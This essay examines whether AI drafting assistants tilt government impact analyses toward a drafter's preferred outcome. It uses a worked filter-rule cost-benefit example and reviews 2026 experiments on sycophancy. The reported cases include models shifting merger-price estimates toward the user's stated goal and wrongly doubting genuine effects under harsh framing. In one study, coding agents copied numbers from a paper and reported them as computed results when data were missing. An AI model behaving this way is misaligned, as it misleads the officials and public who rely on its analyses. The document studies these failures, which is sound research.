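# Whether AI policy drafting assistants absorb the drafter's preferred conclusion

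## What an impact analysis contains and what it means to tilt one

An impact analysis sets out the expected effects of a proposed policy. Governments write one before they adopt regulations, taxes or large public works, so that ministers, legislators and the public can see what the proposal is likely to do. A common kind is the regulatory impact assessment, which covers one proposed rule. It describes the problem the rule addresses, the alternatives, and who would pay and who would gain. A cost-benefit analysis is an impact analysis that puts costs and benefits in money and compares their totals.

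Economists and policy staff in the department that wants the rule usually write the impact analysis, so the same office often proposes a policy and assesses it. In the United States, federal agencies send the analysis of a significant rule for review to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Some officials and advisers now use AI models, the text-generating systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, to draft parts of these analyses. The drafter, meaning the official, adviser or analyst who instructs the assistant and uses its text, often knows which outcome a minister or client wants. If that preference influences the assistant, its findings may shift toward the preferred outcome without any change in the evidence.

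### How one rule can pass or fail

A hypothetical rule requires factories to fit filters. It costs $100m now and yields benefits of $14m a year for ten years, with $11m from fewer hospital admissions and $3m from fewer lost working days. The benefits total $140m before discounting. Economists value a dollar next year at less than a dollar today, because people prefer to have things sooner and because money invested today would grow. The discount rate is the yearly percentage by which they shrink future sums. The $14m that arrives in the tenth year is worth about $7.1m today at a rate of 7%, and about $10.4m at 3%.

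A constant yearly benefit B over n years, discounted at a yearly rate r, is worth B × (1 − (1 + r)^−n) / r today. At 3% over ten years, this multiplies the yearly benefit by 8.53, which gives about $119m, and the rule passes. At 7%, the multiplier falls to 7.02 and the benefits to about $98m, so the rule fails. The result changes from pass to fail at a rate of roughly 6.6%.

If the analysis keeps the 3% rate but leaves out the lost working days, the yearly benefit drops to $11m, the total drops to about $94m, and the rule fails. The cost, the hospital figure and the arithmetic are still correct, and the rate is a standard one. A reader who checks each printed number will find no error, because the error is the omission of the lost working days.

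### The discount rate and the guidance now in force

American agencies take their method from OMB's Circular A-4, and the 2003 version appears to govern in late 2026. OMB had replaced that version in November 2023. According to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *Office of Management and Budget (OMB) Revisions to Circular A-4*, the new text lowered the discount rate to 2% and gave agencies guidance on how costs and benefits fall on different groups and on when to consider global effects. The White House's *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), an executive order, directed OMB to revoke the 2023 circular and reinstate the 2003 one. OMB did so on 12 February 2025, and its list of memoranda, which runs to late June 2026, shows no later change to Circular A-4. The White House requirement for cost-benefit analysis was also still in place in November 2026, when two analysts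 at the Tax Law Center argued for exempting tax and transfer rules from it, in a piece excerpted by Speck (2026), in *Leiserson & Bryant*.

The circular requires agencies to use discount rates of both 3% and 7%, as OMB's *Accounting Methods under EO 14192* confirms. For the filter rule, an agency that follows the circular must therefore report both $119m and $98m. OMB's note also describes a separate tally of the costs that agencies add and remove across all their rules, for which OMB uses only 7% for simplicity. OMB adds that the choice of rate matters less when comparing many actions than when analyzing a particular rule.

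A drafter or an assistant that searches for this year's federal discount rate can find a current, genuine figure that is wrong for regulatory analysis. OMB updates these rates every year in an appendix to Circular A-94, its companion document on the analysis of federal programmes. OMB's director brought back the 1992 text of that circular too, and revoked the 2023 version with immediate effect (Vought (2025), *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*). OMB (2026) warns that the 2026 rates are for lease-purchase decisions and cost-effectiveness studies and do not apply to regulatory analysis. Using one of them there is an ordinary error, and it is evidence of tilt only if it happens more often when it suits the drafter.

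Economists disagree about the right rate. Cordes, one of eight peer reviewers of the 2023 draft, supported a revision with caveats in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (2026). OMB raised its default rate from 1.7% to 2.0% between the April draft and the November text, as Xie records in *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. The harshest critic is the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group, which argues in its *Comments to the Office of Management and Budget* that the rate is an ethical choice that depends on the analyst's preferences and ideology, and that OMB's method is no more defensible than "drawing a number out of a hat". That goes too far, since the method ties the rate to the observed return on government debt. But the group is right that data cannot settle how much weight people alive today should give to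 future generations.

### Other places where judgement enters

To measure what a rule changes, an analyst first has to describe the world without it, which is called the baseline. Suppose Congress has already passed a law that tells factories to fit filters, and the agency's rule repeats that duty and adds some details. A pre-law baseline attributes the benefits and costs of all the filters to the rule, while a post-law baseline attributes only those of the agency's additions. The GW Regulatory Studies Center (2023) compared how the 2003 and 2023 versions of the circular treat this choice. The 2003 text recommends the pre-law baseline where much of a rule restates duties that may take effect by themselves, and allows the post-law one for the parts where the agency has discretion, if the analyst can separate them. The 2023 revision was more favorable to the post-law baseline. It also addressed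 harms that worsen over time, which the baseline should show as worsening. If the harm from unfiltered smoke grows so that the rule's benefits rise by 2% a year from $14m, the filter rule is worth about $106m at a 7% discount rate, and it passes at that rate, where it previously failed.

An analyst must also decide which effects to count, and that choice can change the conclusion. Early in 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency rescinded its finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, along with the vehicle emission standards built on it. The agency claimed this would reduce costs by $1.3 trillion in total. The American Action Forum's *Week in Regulation* (2026) put the part from vehicle technology at nearly $1.1 trillion at a 3% rate. These figures cover the costs that disappear, but a reader also needs to know what benefits disappear with them before drawing a conclusion. In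 *Regulatory Blind Spots* (2026), the law professor Dan Farber complains more generally that the administration's agencies seem to overlook key benefits of the regulations they are rolling back. He is criticizing the agencies' own judgement, and analysts could omit effects to reach a preferred answer long before AI could draft an analysis.

The choice of studies can change the result in much the same way. Suppose the $14m is the midpoint of two competent studies' estimates of the yearly benefit, $11m and $17m. An analyst who cites only the lower study gets $94m at 3%, so the rule fails, while one who cites only the higher study gets about $119m even at 7%. Each could defend the choice on grounds of method, perhaps sincerely.

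The wording of uncertainty can also tilt an analysis. Suppose the evidence supports annual benefits of anywhere from $9m to $19m. At a 3% discount rate, total benefits then lie between about $77m and $162m. "Benefits are likely to exceed costs" is fair if the middle of the range is most probable. "Benefits could fall short of costs by almost a quarter" is also accurate. A minister who reads only the summary would get opposite impressions depending on which sentence it used.

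| What the analyst assumes about the filter rule | Rate | Benefits today | Result against a $100m cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $14m a year for ten years | 2% (the 2023 rate) | $126m | Passes |
| $14m a year for ten years | 3% | $119m | Passes |
| $14m a year for ten years | 7% | $98m | Fails |
| Lost working days omitted, so $11m a year | 3% | $94m | Fails |
| $14m a year, rising 2% a year as the harm grows | 7% | $106m | Passes |
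| $14m a year for eleven years | 7% | $105m | Passes |

The filter rule's benefits are close to its costs. A rule whose benefits were ten times its costs would still show a net benefit after all of these changes. Tilt can most easily change a decision in close cases, where a minister also most needs the analysis.

### What researchers mean by sycophancy

Tilt is a shift in findings, selection of evidence or tone toward the outcome the drafter appears to want, when the available evidence has not changed. The nearest established term in AI research is sycophancy, a model's tendency to match a user's views or wishes at the expense of accuracy. In everyday English a sycophant flatters the powerful for gain, but most researchers use the word only for a pattern in a model's output, because they usually cannot observe an intention behind it.

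They agree on less than the shared word suggests. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, reviewed 70 papers and found the label on quite different behaviours, among them giving way on a fact, praising poor work and holding back criticism. They sorted the behaviours by two questions. Does the model defer to the user's position, or to the user as a person? And does it do so openly, or through framing, omission and tone? Of the 70 papers, 44 covered open deference on matters that someone can check, such as a model that drops a correct answer when the user objects. Only 16 covered the quiet kind on matters of opinion, where a model favours the user's leaning through selective evidence, hedging or missing alternatives. (A paper could count under more than one heading.)

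The difference matters in practice. Ye and colleagues point to two benchmarks, or standard tests, that give opposite results for Google's Gemini models. Gemini was the most sycophantic on SycEval, which measures whether a model gives in when a user disputes a fact. It was the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which measures whether a model validates users and accepts their framing when they ask for advice. Both results can be right because the tests measure different behavior. A government that bought an assistant for its good SycEval score would have learned little about whether it leaves inconvenient benefits out of an analysis.

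The same researchers asked 106 experts to rate 24 behaviours on a scale from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). About 94% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems. The average ranking of the behaviours was stable, but individual experts differed widely (the reliability of a single expert's ratings was 0.18, where 1 would mean perfect agreement). Most of the disagreement was about warmth and deference toward the user as a person. The experts largely agreed about sycophancy toward the user's positions, rating quiet forms 1.20 on average and open forms 1.13. The quiet forms included selectively presenting information to support a user's opinion. So specialists regard slanted selection as sycophancy, though they have studied it much less than plain capitulation.

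Agreement alone is a poor measure of sycophancy, because users are often right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, uses "sycophancy" only for inappropriate agreement, in which a model endorses what users assert, want or think of themselves when it should have corrected them, added a caveat or held its ground. Its grading scheme assesses how well supported the user's claim is before assessing the model's response. A model that strongly challenges a valid claim has made a separate mistake, which the paper calls inappropriate pushback. This definition is more useful for policy drafting, because an official who believes that a rule will pass, and has the evidence for it, should get an analysis that supports the belief.

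### Four routes from a preference to a finding

A drafter's preference can tilt an impact analysis through its estimates. The assistant changes a number or a choice behind a number. For example, it might put the yearly benefit of the filters at $14.3m when the evidence supports $14m, which is just enough for the rule's benefits to exceed its costs at a 7% discount rate. A 2% change in one input is hard to notice, but someone with the data can find it by redoing the calculation.

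Tilt can also enter through the verdict, the statement in words of what the estimates show. Two drafts could include the same table, correctly giving $119m at 3% and $98m at 7%, yet one could conclude that the rule's benefits justify its costs and the other that the case for the rule is not robust. The duty to report both rates doesn't determine how the verdict is worded. The wording matters because many readers never reach the table.

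The missing $3m is an example of omission, in which the assistant leaves out an effect, a study, an alternative policy or counterevidence (relevant evidence that weakens the conclusion being drafted). A reviewer can find the gap only if they know what the draft should have contained, and someone who asked an assistant to summarise a literature may have done so to avoid reading it.

An analysis can be tilted through tone even when the numbers, the verdict and the selection of evidence stay the same. For example, one draft may call a cost "modest" and another "substantial", or a doubt may move from the summary to an annex. Tone is the weakest form of tilt and the hardest to score, because two careful writers would differ in tone even if neither preferred a particular conclusion. The forms of tilt can also combine, as when a shorter list of studies leads to a softer verdict.

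### Holding the evidence fixed

To test for tilt, a researcher keeps the evidence the same, changes only the signalled preference, and checks whether the findings change. For example, the researcher gives an assistant the data on the filter rule and asks for an assessment. In a second session, the researcher repeats the data and the request but adds a sentence saying that the minister has promised to bring in the rule. In a third, the added sentence says that the minister has promised to scrap it. The added sentence is framing, meaning wording that signals a direction without adding evidence. If the estimates, the verdict or the list of effects shift towards the minister's position, the assistant has tilted. This is a paired-prompt test, and a government could use it to audit its own tools.

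Models often give different answers to the same request, so the researcher has to repeat each version many times and check whether answers differ more between versions than within one. It also helps to include versions that signal a preference for regulation and versions that signal one against it. If the test has only a favourable version and a neutral one, an assistant already inclined toward regulation might show no change because its neutral answer was already as favourable as it could be.

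However, the method only detects whether an assistant's analysis changes with what the minister wants, so it misses errors that appear regardless. An assistant that always left out lost working days would pass every time and still produce bad analyses. Catching that kind of error requires someone who knows the right answer.

### When an assistant should follow the drafter

A trade association that asks for a submission against the filter rule is entitled to one that argues against it. A minister's speech or a brief headed "the case for the rule" can also take a side, because readers can see who is speaking and adjust for it. An assistant that gives one side its best arguments in such a document has done what it was asked to do, but it still should not use false figures.

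Value choices are a second legitimate reason to follow instructions. Elected governments may decide how much to favour the present over the future, or whether a dollar should count for more when it goes to a poor household, and they may decide differently from their predecessors, as the two reversals of Circular A-4 illustrate. If officials lawfully instruct an assistant to use 7%, it should use 7% and state the rate. If it only infers from the minister's hostility to the rule that 7% would be welcome, it should not drop the 3% column and present the result as what the evidence shows. Authority over the discount rate also does not extend to the number of hospital admissions, which is a matter of fact.

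A preference that carries information is harder to judge. An engineer who says that the filters will cost more than the studies assume may be relying on twenty years of fitting them. One definition that Ye and colleagues collected, from Atwell and colleagues (2025), allows for this. It counts a model as sycophantic to the extent that it shifts toward the user's position further than a rational agent would after seeing the same evidence. Suppose officials back a rule twice as often when its benefits exceed its costs as when they do not. An assistant that starts at even odds that the benefits exceed the costs should move to two to one when it learns that officials back the rule. If officials back rules equally often in both cases, the assistant should not move at all. As Ye and colleagues also note, it is difficult to decide what the rational shift would have been.

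If the assistant adjusts an estimate in an impact analysis to fit what the minister wants, and the minister then reads the estimate as independent support, the minister's opinion has been counted twice. The analysis should include the engineer's experience as attributed evidence, so that readers can weigh it, but a wish for the rule to pass should not affect the estimates.

Value judgements go into nearly every baseline and rate in an assessment, and some would object that the line between advocacy and analysis is therefore a fiction. But readers of an assessment presented as neutral can accept those judgements, as long as they know its findings would have been the same had the minister wanted the opposite. If the findings would have changed, readers can learn from a favourable analysis only that someone wanted one.

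A drafter can also tilt an analysis by relabelling what the assistant wrote. The drafter may ask for the strongest case for the filter rule, get a one-sided answer, and paste it into the official assessment under the heading "Expected effects". A test of the assistant alone would not catch this, because the one-sided answer was a proper response to a fair request.

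## Experiments in which the right answer is known

If an assistant's findings change with the drafter's wishes, at least one version is unreliable, but with real data it may be impossible to tell which. Some researchers therefore build a dataset containing an effect of known size and ask a model to find it. Any difference between the model's answer and the known effect is an error.

### A simulated hospital merger

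In an experiment from February 2026, researchers gave fourteen models invented price records for 50 hospitals and asked how mergers had affected prices. A competition authority asks much the same question when it reviews mergers it allowed.

Economists usually estimate a merger's effect on prices with a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose the average price at merging hospitals rises from $5,000 to $5,400, while at other hospitals it rises from $5,000 to $5,200. A before-and-after comparison would attribute $400 to the merger. Difference-in-differences subtracts the $200 rise at the other hospitals and attributes the remaining $200 to the merger. It assumes that prices in both groups would have risen by the same amount without the merger.

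The simulated records run from January 2014 to December 2018 and cover six departments. Eighteen hospitals merge on staggered dates from January 2016. The mergers eventually raise prices by about 8% in cardiology, 10% in maternity and 7% in emergency rooms, and have no effect in the other three. These increases build up gradually, in some departments over two years. The researchers also added seasonal swings, random shocks, missing records and general price growth of 0.3% a month. That growth alone makes the average price after January 2016 about 9% higher than the average before it, so an analyst who ignored the comparison hospitals would greatly overstate the effect.

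At the end of the period, prices are 8.3% higher in the three affected departments, or 4.17% higher on average across all six. The average increase over the whole period after the mergers, including the early months when little had happened, is 1.8% with a common version of the method and 2.2% with a version designed for staggered dates. An analyst can defend any of these figures by explaining what it measures, but a finding of no effect or of a fall in prices is wrong.

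The researchers worded the request in three ways. The neutral version began "I want to determine whether hospitals raise prices post merger". The positive version began "I want to show that hospitals raise prices post merger", and the negative one "I want to show that hospitals did not raise prices post merger". The neutral version then asked the model to use the data to determine the effect, and the other two asked it to show the effect. Most models answered each version 30 times. Google's models answered each 15 times because they cost far more to run.

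The most accurate models generally raised their estimates when the user wanted a price increase and lowered them towards zero when the user wanted none. The drop was especially large in the newest flagship models of the time: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and xAI's Grok-4. Older and smaller models generally kept more of their original estimate when the user wanted no increase, but their original estimates were less accurate, with Gemini 2.5 Flash's among the least accurate.

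The request also affected the choice of method, with models controlling for fixed differences between hospitals most often when the request was neutral. Few responses to any version accounted for the fact that the price increases built up gradually, and those that did came disproportionately from leading models asked to show an increase. Accounting for the build-up is correct, but it also makes the effect look larger. A reviewer who checked only whether the method was sound would have approved these analyses, even though the same models seldom took that step when it did not help the user.

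The researchers call this pattern goal-conditioned analytical sycophancy. The user states a goal without claiming that anything is true, and the model's analysis shifts towards that goal even though the evidence is the same. Tests that check whether a model gives in to a user's false belief would not detect this pattern.

"I want to show" could be read as a request for advocacy, not analysis. The researchers reply that a helpful assistant could present the results charitably or suggest other analyses while keeping its estimates fixed. That is a good answer when a model falsely reports no effect, but a weaker one when a model moves from 4.17% to 1.8%, because an advocate may choose the less damaging of two sound figures. The phrase is also a blunter cue than a minister's known preference, so the experiment mainly shows what happens when a drafter asks for the conclusion outright.

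An official might use an assistant to summarise an evaluation of mergers that the minister had approved. If the assistant reports no price increase because the official asked it to show none, the summary is false. The summary could also mislead with a correct figure, by reporting a 1.8% increase but leaving out that the increase had reached 4.17% by the end.

GPT-5.2 extracted the findings from all the responses, including its own, after the researchers had removed the model names and requests. A research assistant who coded 46 responses by hand agreed with GPT-5.2 on statistical significance in about 95% of cases, so scoring errors are unlikely to explain the main pattern. The researchers also repeated the experiment with the hospitals renamed as shops and the prices as revenue. The results were similar, so it is unlikely that the models were reacting to the subject of health care. But the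 underlying numbers were the same apart from their scale, so this was not a test on new data.

### Wrong facts and a changed tone

Another experiment from 2026 separated what a model claims from how it sounds. The researchers simulated four kinds of result, which an official might meet when evaluating a job-training scheme:

- The scheme has a genuine effect.
- The scheme only appears to work, because of a confound, an outside factor such as more motivated people signing up. A further check of the data exposes it.
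- The scheme has no visible effect in a study large enough to have found one.
- The scheme has no visible effect in a study too small to tell. Statisticians call this an underpowered null, and the correct reading is that the question is still open.

The researchers combined each kind of result with four framings, ranging from a neutral request to an instruction to search exhaustively for reasons to discredit or support the finding. They collected 480 responses, 30 for each of the 16 combinations. For each response, they recorded whether its factual claim departed from the correct reading (a factual shift) and whether only its tone had changed (a tonal shift).

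Factual errors were concentrated in two combinations of effect and framing. In one, the effect was genuine and the framing was harshly critical, and 97% of responses wrongly doubted the effect. An official who asks an assistant to criticise an evaluation harshly, perhaps as a precaution before publication, could therefore receive a summary that dismisses a scheme that works.

The other combination paired the underpowered null with an instruction to look for a significant result. All 30 responses misread the data, usually by stating confidently that there was no effect, which the study was too small to show. The framing caused this serious error, but it is not tilt, because the error usually went against what the user wanted. A long search that found nothing may have looked like strong evidence of no effect. An official who hoped to save a small pilot scheme could wrongly be told that it had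 failed.

Framing produced no factual shift in the 120 responses about the confounded data. One check was enough to determine the right answer in that dataset, and the models did not try to explain away its result. An official summarising an evaluation with such a check has some protection against a slanted summary, provided that the assistant runs the check and reports the result. Many policy evaluations have no single decisive check, and experiments on real datasets also suggest that framing influences models more easily when the method leaves more choices open.

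Tone changed far more often than facts did. For all four kinds of result, responses contained the most hedging words under the harsh framing. The instruction to look for significance changed the tone in only 13% of responses about confounded data, which was not clearly different from the rate under the neutral request. It changed the tone in 90% of responses about the large study with no effect and 97% of those about the small one. Responses were supposed to be scored as tonal shifts only if their factual claim stayed correct, but every response about the small study under this instruction also had a factual error. The two scores evidently overlap there, so the 97% cannot be read as a rate of harmless changes in tone.

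A tonal shift in an official's summary could mean that the summary reports the scheme's effect correctly but adds so many caveats that a minister thinks the result is weak, and a fact-check would find no errors.

These percentages come from responses to extreme requests. Few officials would order an exhaustive search for reasons to discredit a finding, and a milder instruction might have much less effect. A language model also judged the responses, and such judges make errors, particularly about tone.

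### Smaller cues, and no cue at all

Models can also change their verdicts in response to a remark about earlier research. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, Liu (2026) gave models simulated monthly investment returns and eight series that might predict them. Each model had to build a forecast and decide whether it would beat the historical average. In some runs Liu added a sentence saying that prior research pointed to a real signal, and in others one saying that such forecasting was very unlikely to work.

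All three commercial models that Liu tested this way gave a larger share of positive verdicts with the encouraging sentence than with the discouraging one, including on data with no signal. The difference was 29 percentage points for Claude Opus 5.5, 40 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 53 for GPT-6.1 Terra. A flaw in these datasets let some forecasts, most of them Terra's, exploit repeated sequences of returns. When Liu counted all of those runs against the pattern, Terra's difference was still 42 points.

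Some movement was reasonable, because a report of earlier research is informative. But the sentence named no study, and the models could not check it. An official who writes "the literature shows that this works" at the top of a request may get a more favourable reading of a new evaluation.

In a separate experiment, Liu told the models to report success only if a signal was statistically significant at the 5% level after accounting for everything they had tried. An analyst following that standard should raise a false alarm in no more than about one in twenty cases with no signal. The instruction nearly eliminated false alarms, but the models also missed many more real signals.

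| Model | Positive verdicts after discouraging sentence | With no added sentence | After encouraging sentence | False alarms, before and after the 5% rule | Real signals reported, before and after the 5% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 32% | 46% | 61% | 34%, 3% | 74%, 45% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 19% | 38% | 59% | 20%, 0% | 59%, 6% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 34% | 68% | 87% | 41%, 1% | 71%, 15% |

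The signals in the last column were weak, but so are the effects of many policies. If an official imposes a strict standard of proof and Sol then reports that a scheme had no detectable effect, the summary is very little evidence of whether the scheme works. The standard helps prevent false claims of success, but an official who wanted a scheme to fail could also use it to justify a finding of no effect.

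Models can reach different conclusions from the same numbers even when the user signals no preference. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, Yang (2026) gave four models 20,000 invented health records in which an exposure caused throat cancer, and asked whether it did. Yang labelled the exposure alcohol in some runs and COVID-19 vaccination in others, but kept every number the same. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GLM-5.2 consistently found harm from alcohol but usually did not find harm from vaccination. When asked beforehand, all four models had rated alcohol as the more likely cause.

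The models often reached the wrong answer through their choice of specification, the full set of choices behind a statistical analysis. The records included follow-up visits and medication use, both measured after the exposure, and adjusting for them hid part of the harm. Claude Opus 4.8 preferred a specification with this mistake in 6% of the alcohol runs and 66% of the vaccination runs. Yang then built a second dataset in which the exposure was harmless but the same adjustment made it look harmful. There, Opus never preferred the mistaken specification, while GLM-5.2 preferred it in 20% of the alcohol runs and none of the vaccination runs. If the models had believed that the adjustment suited vaccines better than alcohol, they should have favoured it for vaccines in both datasets.

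Clearer instructions helped only partly. With the original request, GLM-5.2 found harm from alcohol in all runs and harm from vaccination in 12%. The vaccination figure rose to 28% when Yang specified that the question was about the total effect, and to 46% when Yang also pointed out which measurements came after the exposure.

Nobody in Yang's experiment expressed a wish, so the differences are not tilt. But they show that an assistant's answer to a neutral request can be a poor standard of accuracy. An official who asks neutrally for a summary of a vaccine evaluation might get one that reflects assumptions already built into the model. A paired-prompt test would not reveal this, because both versions of the request would concern the same vaccine.

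### Whether more capable models tilt more

In the merger experiment, the models that best recovered the true effects under the neutral request were often the ones that changed their estimates most when the user wanted no effect. The researchers describe this as a trade-off between intelligence (accuracy under neutral wording) and integrity (stability when the wording signals a wish). They suggest that a more capable model knows more ways to analyse the data and is better at picking up hints in a request, which together help it find the answer the user wants. But they also recognise that capability could protect a model by helping it see that a wish is not evidence. They leave open whether developers could remove the trade-off through training.

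Part of the trade-off may come from how the researchers measured integrity. They calculated what share of a model's neutral estimate disappeared under the negative request. A model whose estimate falls from 4% to 1% has lost three quarters of it. A model that misses the effect and reports zero both times has lost nothing, so it gets a perfect integrity score. This cannot account for every inaccurate model, since one that overestimates the effect can still lower its estimate. Still, a measure that included the positive request would have been fairer to models that find real effects.

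A similar problem affects a comparison in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026). OpenAI's o3 abandoned correct answers under pressure more often than its GPT-4.1 (18% versus 13%), but GPT-4.1 was already so inclined to accept claims as true that it had little room to agree more. Across all six models compared, this initial inclination was only weakly related to how often a model gave way.

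The merger sample is also small, with only fourteen models from four companies. Running each model 30 times makes its own score more precise, but a claim about models in general still rests on those fourteen. Even if they were unrelated, a correlation of 0.5 between accuracy and instability would not pass the usual 5% test, and models from the same company share data and training methods. The more accurate models were also newer, so a change in how companies train their models, rather than capability itself, could have produced the pattern.

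Results from other tasks are mixed. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) gives some support to the trade-off. On 100 hard mathematics problems, GPT-5.1 followed a wrong hint eight times and the much weaker GPT-3.5 never did, apparently because it could not construct an argument leading to the hinted answer. On easier problems, however, GPT-3.5 followed wrong hints 24–32% of the time, so it was resistant only when the problems were too hard for it.

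The largest comparison found the opposite. De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 56 models that anyone can download and run. They measured how strongly each model preferred the true answer before any pressure separately from how far pressure moved it, so that a model with little room to move would not be mistaken for one that resisted. Among models trained to follow instructions, the larger ones preferred the truth more strongly and moved less. But the largest model was small compared with today's leading systems, and the test used multiple-choice questions of fact, where the pressure was an endorsement of a false answer. Knowing a fact firmly may not help much when an analyst has to choose between several reasonable methods.

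Studies have found little change in models' sycophancy over time. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) compared generations of Google's Gemini and found that Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview resisted sycophancy about as well as Gemini 2.0 Flash, although scores on a test of graduate-level science rose from 62% to 92% between the two. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) plotted the sycophancy of many models against their release dates and found no significant upward trend since 2024. Current models differ widely, with failure rates in *FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy in conversation, ranging from 26% for Grok 4.6 to 64% for Gemini 3.8 Flash among eight recent models.

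The evidence does not show that better models generally tilt more, and it gives no reason to expect tilt to disappear as models improve. Results for OpenAI's Sol models suggest that tilt depends heavily on the task. In Yang's experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol was the steadiest of the four models. Its yes-or-no conclusions did not change with the label in the medical and geopolitical tasks, and it often applied one fixed rule of analysis whatever the intermediate results. In Liu's experiment, one sentence changed the later GPT-6.1 Sol's rate of positive verdicts by 40 points. To find out whether an assistant will tilt its evaluations, a department would have to test that model on that kind of work, because it could not predict the tilt from the model's accuracy score or its predecessor's record.

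## Experiments in which agents analyse real data under pressure

A department's records are messier than simulated ones. They have gaps, and there are often several reasonable ways to measure the same thing. In four studies from 2026, researchers gave real data to AI agents and varied how strongly the request favoured one result. Nobody knew the true effects, so the researchers compared the agents' findings with published ones or with each other.

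### How an agent gets from data to a report

An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a program that runs code. The model writes some code, the program runs it, and the model reads the output before writing more. Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026), in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, built an agent that could run Python code, type commands, look at images and record its reasoning. Each analysis was limited to 100 messages or $5 of computing. Within those limits, the agent had to find the relevant columns in the data, clean them, choose a statistical method, run it, and report an estimate and a verdict.

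Most of these steps involve a choice. Suppose a department wants to estimate the hospital benefits of the filter rule from the records of towns where factories have already fitted filters. The agent could count all admissions or only those for breathing problems. It could use any of three periods and any of four sets of control variables (other influences on health, such as age and smoking, that the analysis adjusts for). It could keep or drop two towns with odd records, and it could calculate the margin of error in either of two ways. These choices give 2 × 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 96 specifications, and a competent economist might defend any of them.

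Suppose that one in ten of these specifications shows a statistically significant fall in admissions. An agent that reports one specification picked at random has a 10% chance of finding such a fall. An agent that makes twenty random picks and reports the most favourable has a chance of 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. Even if the second agent made no mistake in any single analysis, it misleads the official by leaving out the other nineteen. Researchers call this specification search, or p-hacking when the aim is to reach statistical significance.

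An agent can also drift towards a result without comparing finished analyses. If it adjusts its method after seeing each result, it may fit the method to chance patterns in the data, even though every adjustment looks sensible.

Analysts disagree even when nobody is searching for a particular answer. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, cite a many-analysts study in which 29 independent teams used the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to darker-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence that they do, and nine did not. Organising 29 teams takes months, but an agent can produce as many analyses in an afternoon.

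In *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science*, Jessica Hullman (2026) describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to reproduce one of her papers and vary its main choices. With little guidance, it produced many versions of the analysis, much faster than she or a graduate student could have. It then summarised them by counting how often the result was significant. Hullman objects that the versions are not a random sample, so the count has no clear meaning. If an agent tells an official that a rule's benefits exceed its costs in 80 of 96 versions, that does not mean there is an 83% chance that they do. The agent could raise that share by adding more versions of a favourable choice.

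### Telling an agent what to expect

Holtdirk and colleagues applied the mildest pressure of the four studies. For each of 180 published studies from psychology, economics and political science, they gave their agent the data, the paper and a short claim to test. The agent had to calculate its own answer rather than copy the paper's. One version of the instructions was neutral, another told the agent to act as a supportive reviewer who expects the claim to hold, and a third told it to act as a sceptical reviewer who doubts it. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.7 and analysed each study five times per version.

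The wording made little difference. The agent's majority verdict matched the original conclusion in 80% of studies with neutral wording, 82% with supportive wording and 77% with sceptical wording. Its average estimate was within 0.05 of the published one in 24%, 24% and 28% of studies respectively, on a standard scale of effect size where 0.2 is a small effect. The verdicts moved in the direction of the wording, but the five-point gap between supportive and sceptical wording amounts to only eight or nine studies. Holtdirk and colleagues see no clear evidence of a systematic effect.

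Parts of the design would have kept any difference small. The instructions told the agent to commit to one reasonable analysis, which discouraged it from searching through alternatives. A majority vote over five runs also removes changes in only one or two of them. The neutral version still contained signals, because every claim named a direction and the paper contained the published answer.

That common signal may have mattered more than the reviewer's attitude. Human analysts had already reanalysed 84 of the studies, and the agent produced a usable estimate for 82 of those. The agent reached the original conclusion in 95% of the 82, and the humans did so in 83%. The agent's estimates also correlated much more strongly with the original ones (0.46) than with the humans' (0.11). The researchers warn against reading this as greater accuracy, since their set-up may have steered the agent towards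 a narrow range of analyses near the published result. The agent recovered about as many effect sizes when it received only the abstract, but an abstract usually states the finding too. An official who attaches an earlier evaluation and asks neutrally for a fresh look may therefore get an answer close to the earlier one.

The agreement on verdicts is also of limited reassurance for a cost-benefit analysis, because the agent usually agreed with the original study about whether an effect existed but usually disagreed about its size. Yearly benefits of $11m and $14m would both support the claim that filters improve health, but at a 3% discount rate the filter rule passes only with $14m.

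### Giving an agent an answer to match

Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, told agents which answer to aim for. They gave Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex the original data and code of 54 papers and asked 221 questions about the results. For ten questions the necessary data were missing, and the correct response was to say so. With only the data and code, both agents did so every time. When the researchers added the published paper and an instruction to favour results that matched it, accuracy on the ten questions fell to 70% for Claude Code and 60% for Codex. Instead of saying that data were missing, the agents sometimes took numbers from the paper and reported them as results.

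The instruction was only part of the cause. In separate runs, the researchers supplied the paper without telling the agents to match it:

| What the agent received | Claude Code, accuracy on the ten questions | Codex, accuracy on the ten questions |
|---|---|---|
| Data and code | 100% | 100% |
| Data, code and the published paper | 63% | 90% |
| Data, code, the paper and an instruction to match it | 70% | 60% |

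Claude Code's accuracy dropped when it had the paper, and the instruction did not lower it further. Codex stayed fairly accurate with the paper but became much less accurate with the instruction. Each figure is based on only 30 answers, from ten questions in three runs. Claude Code's rise from 63% to 70% is a difference of two answers, and Codex's fall from 90% to 60% is a difference of nine.

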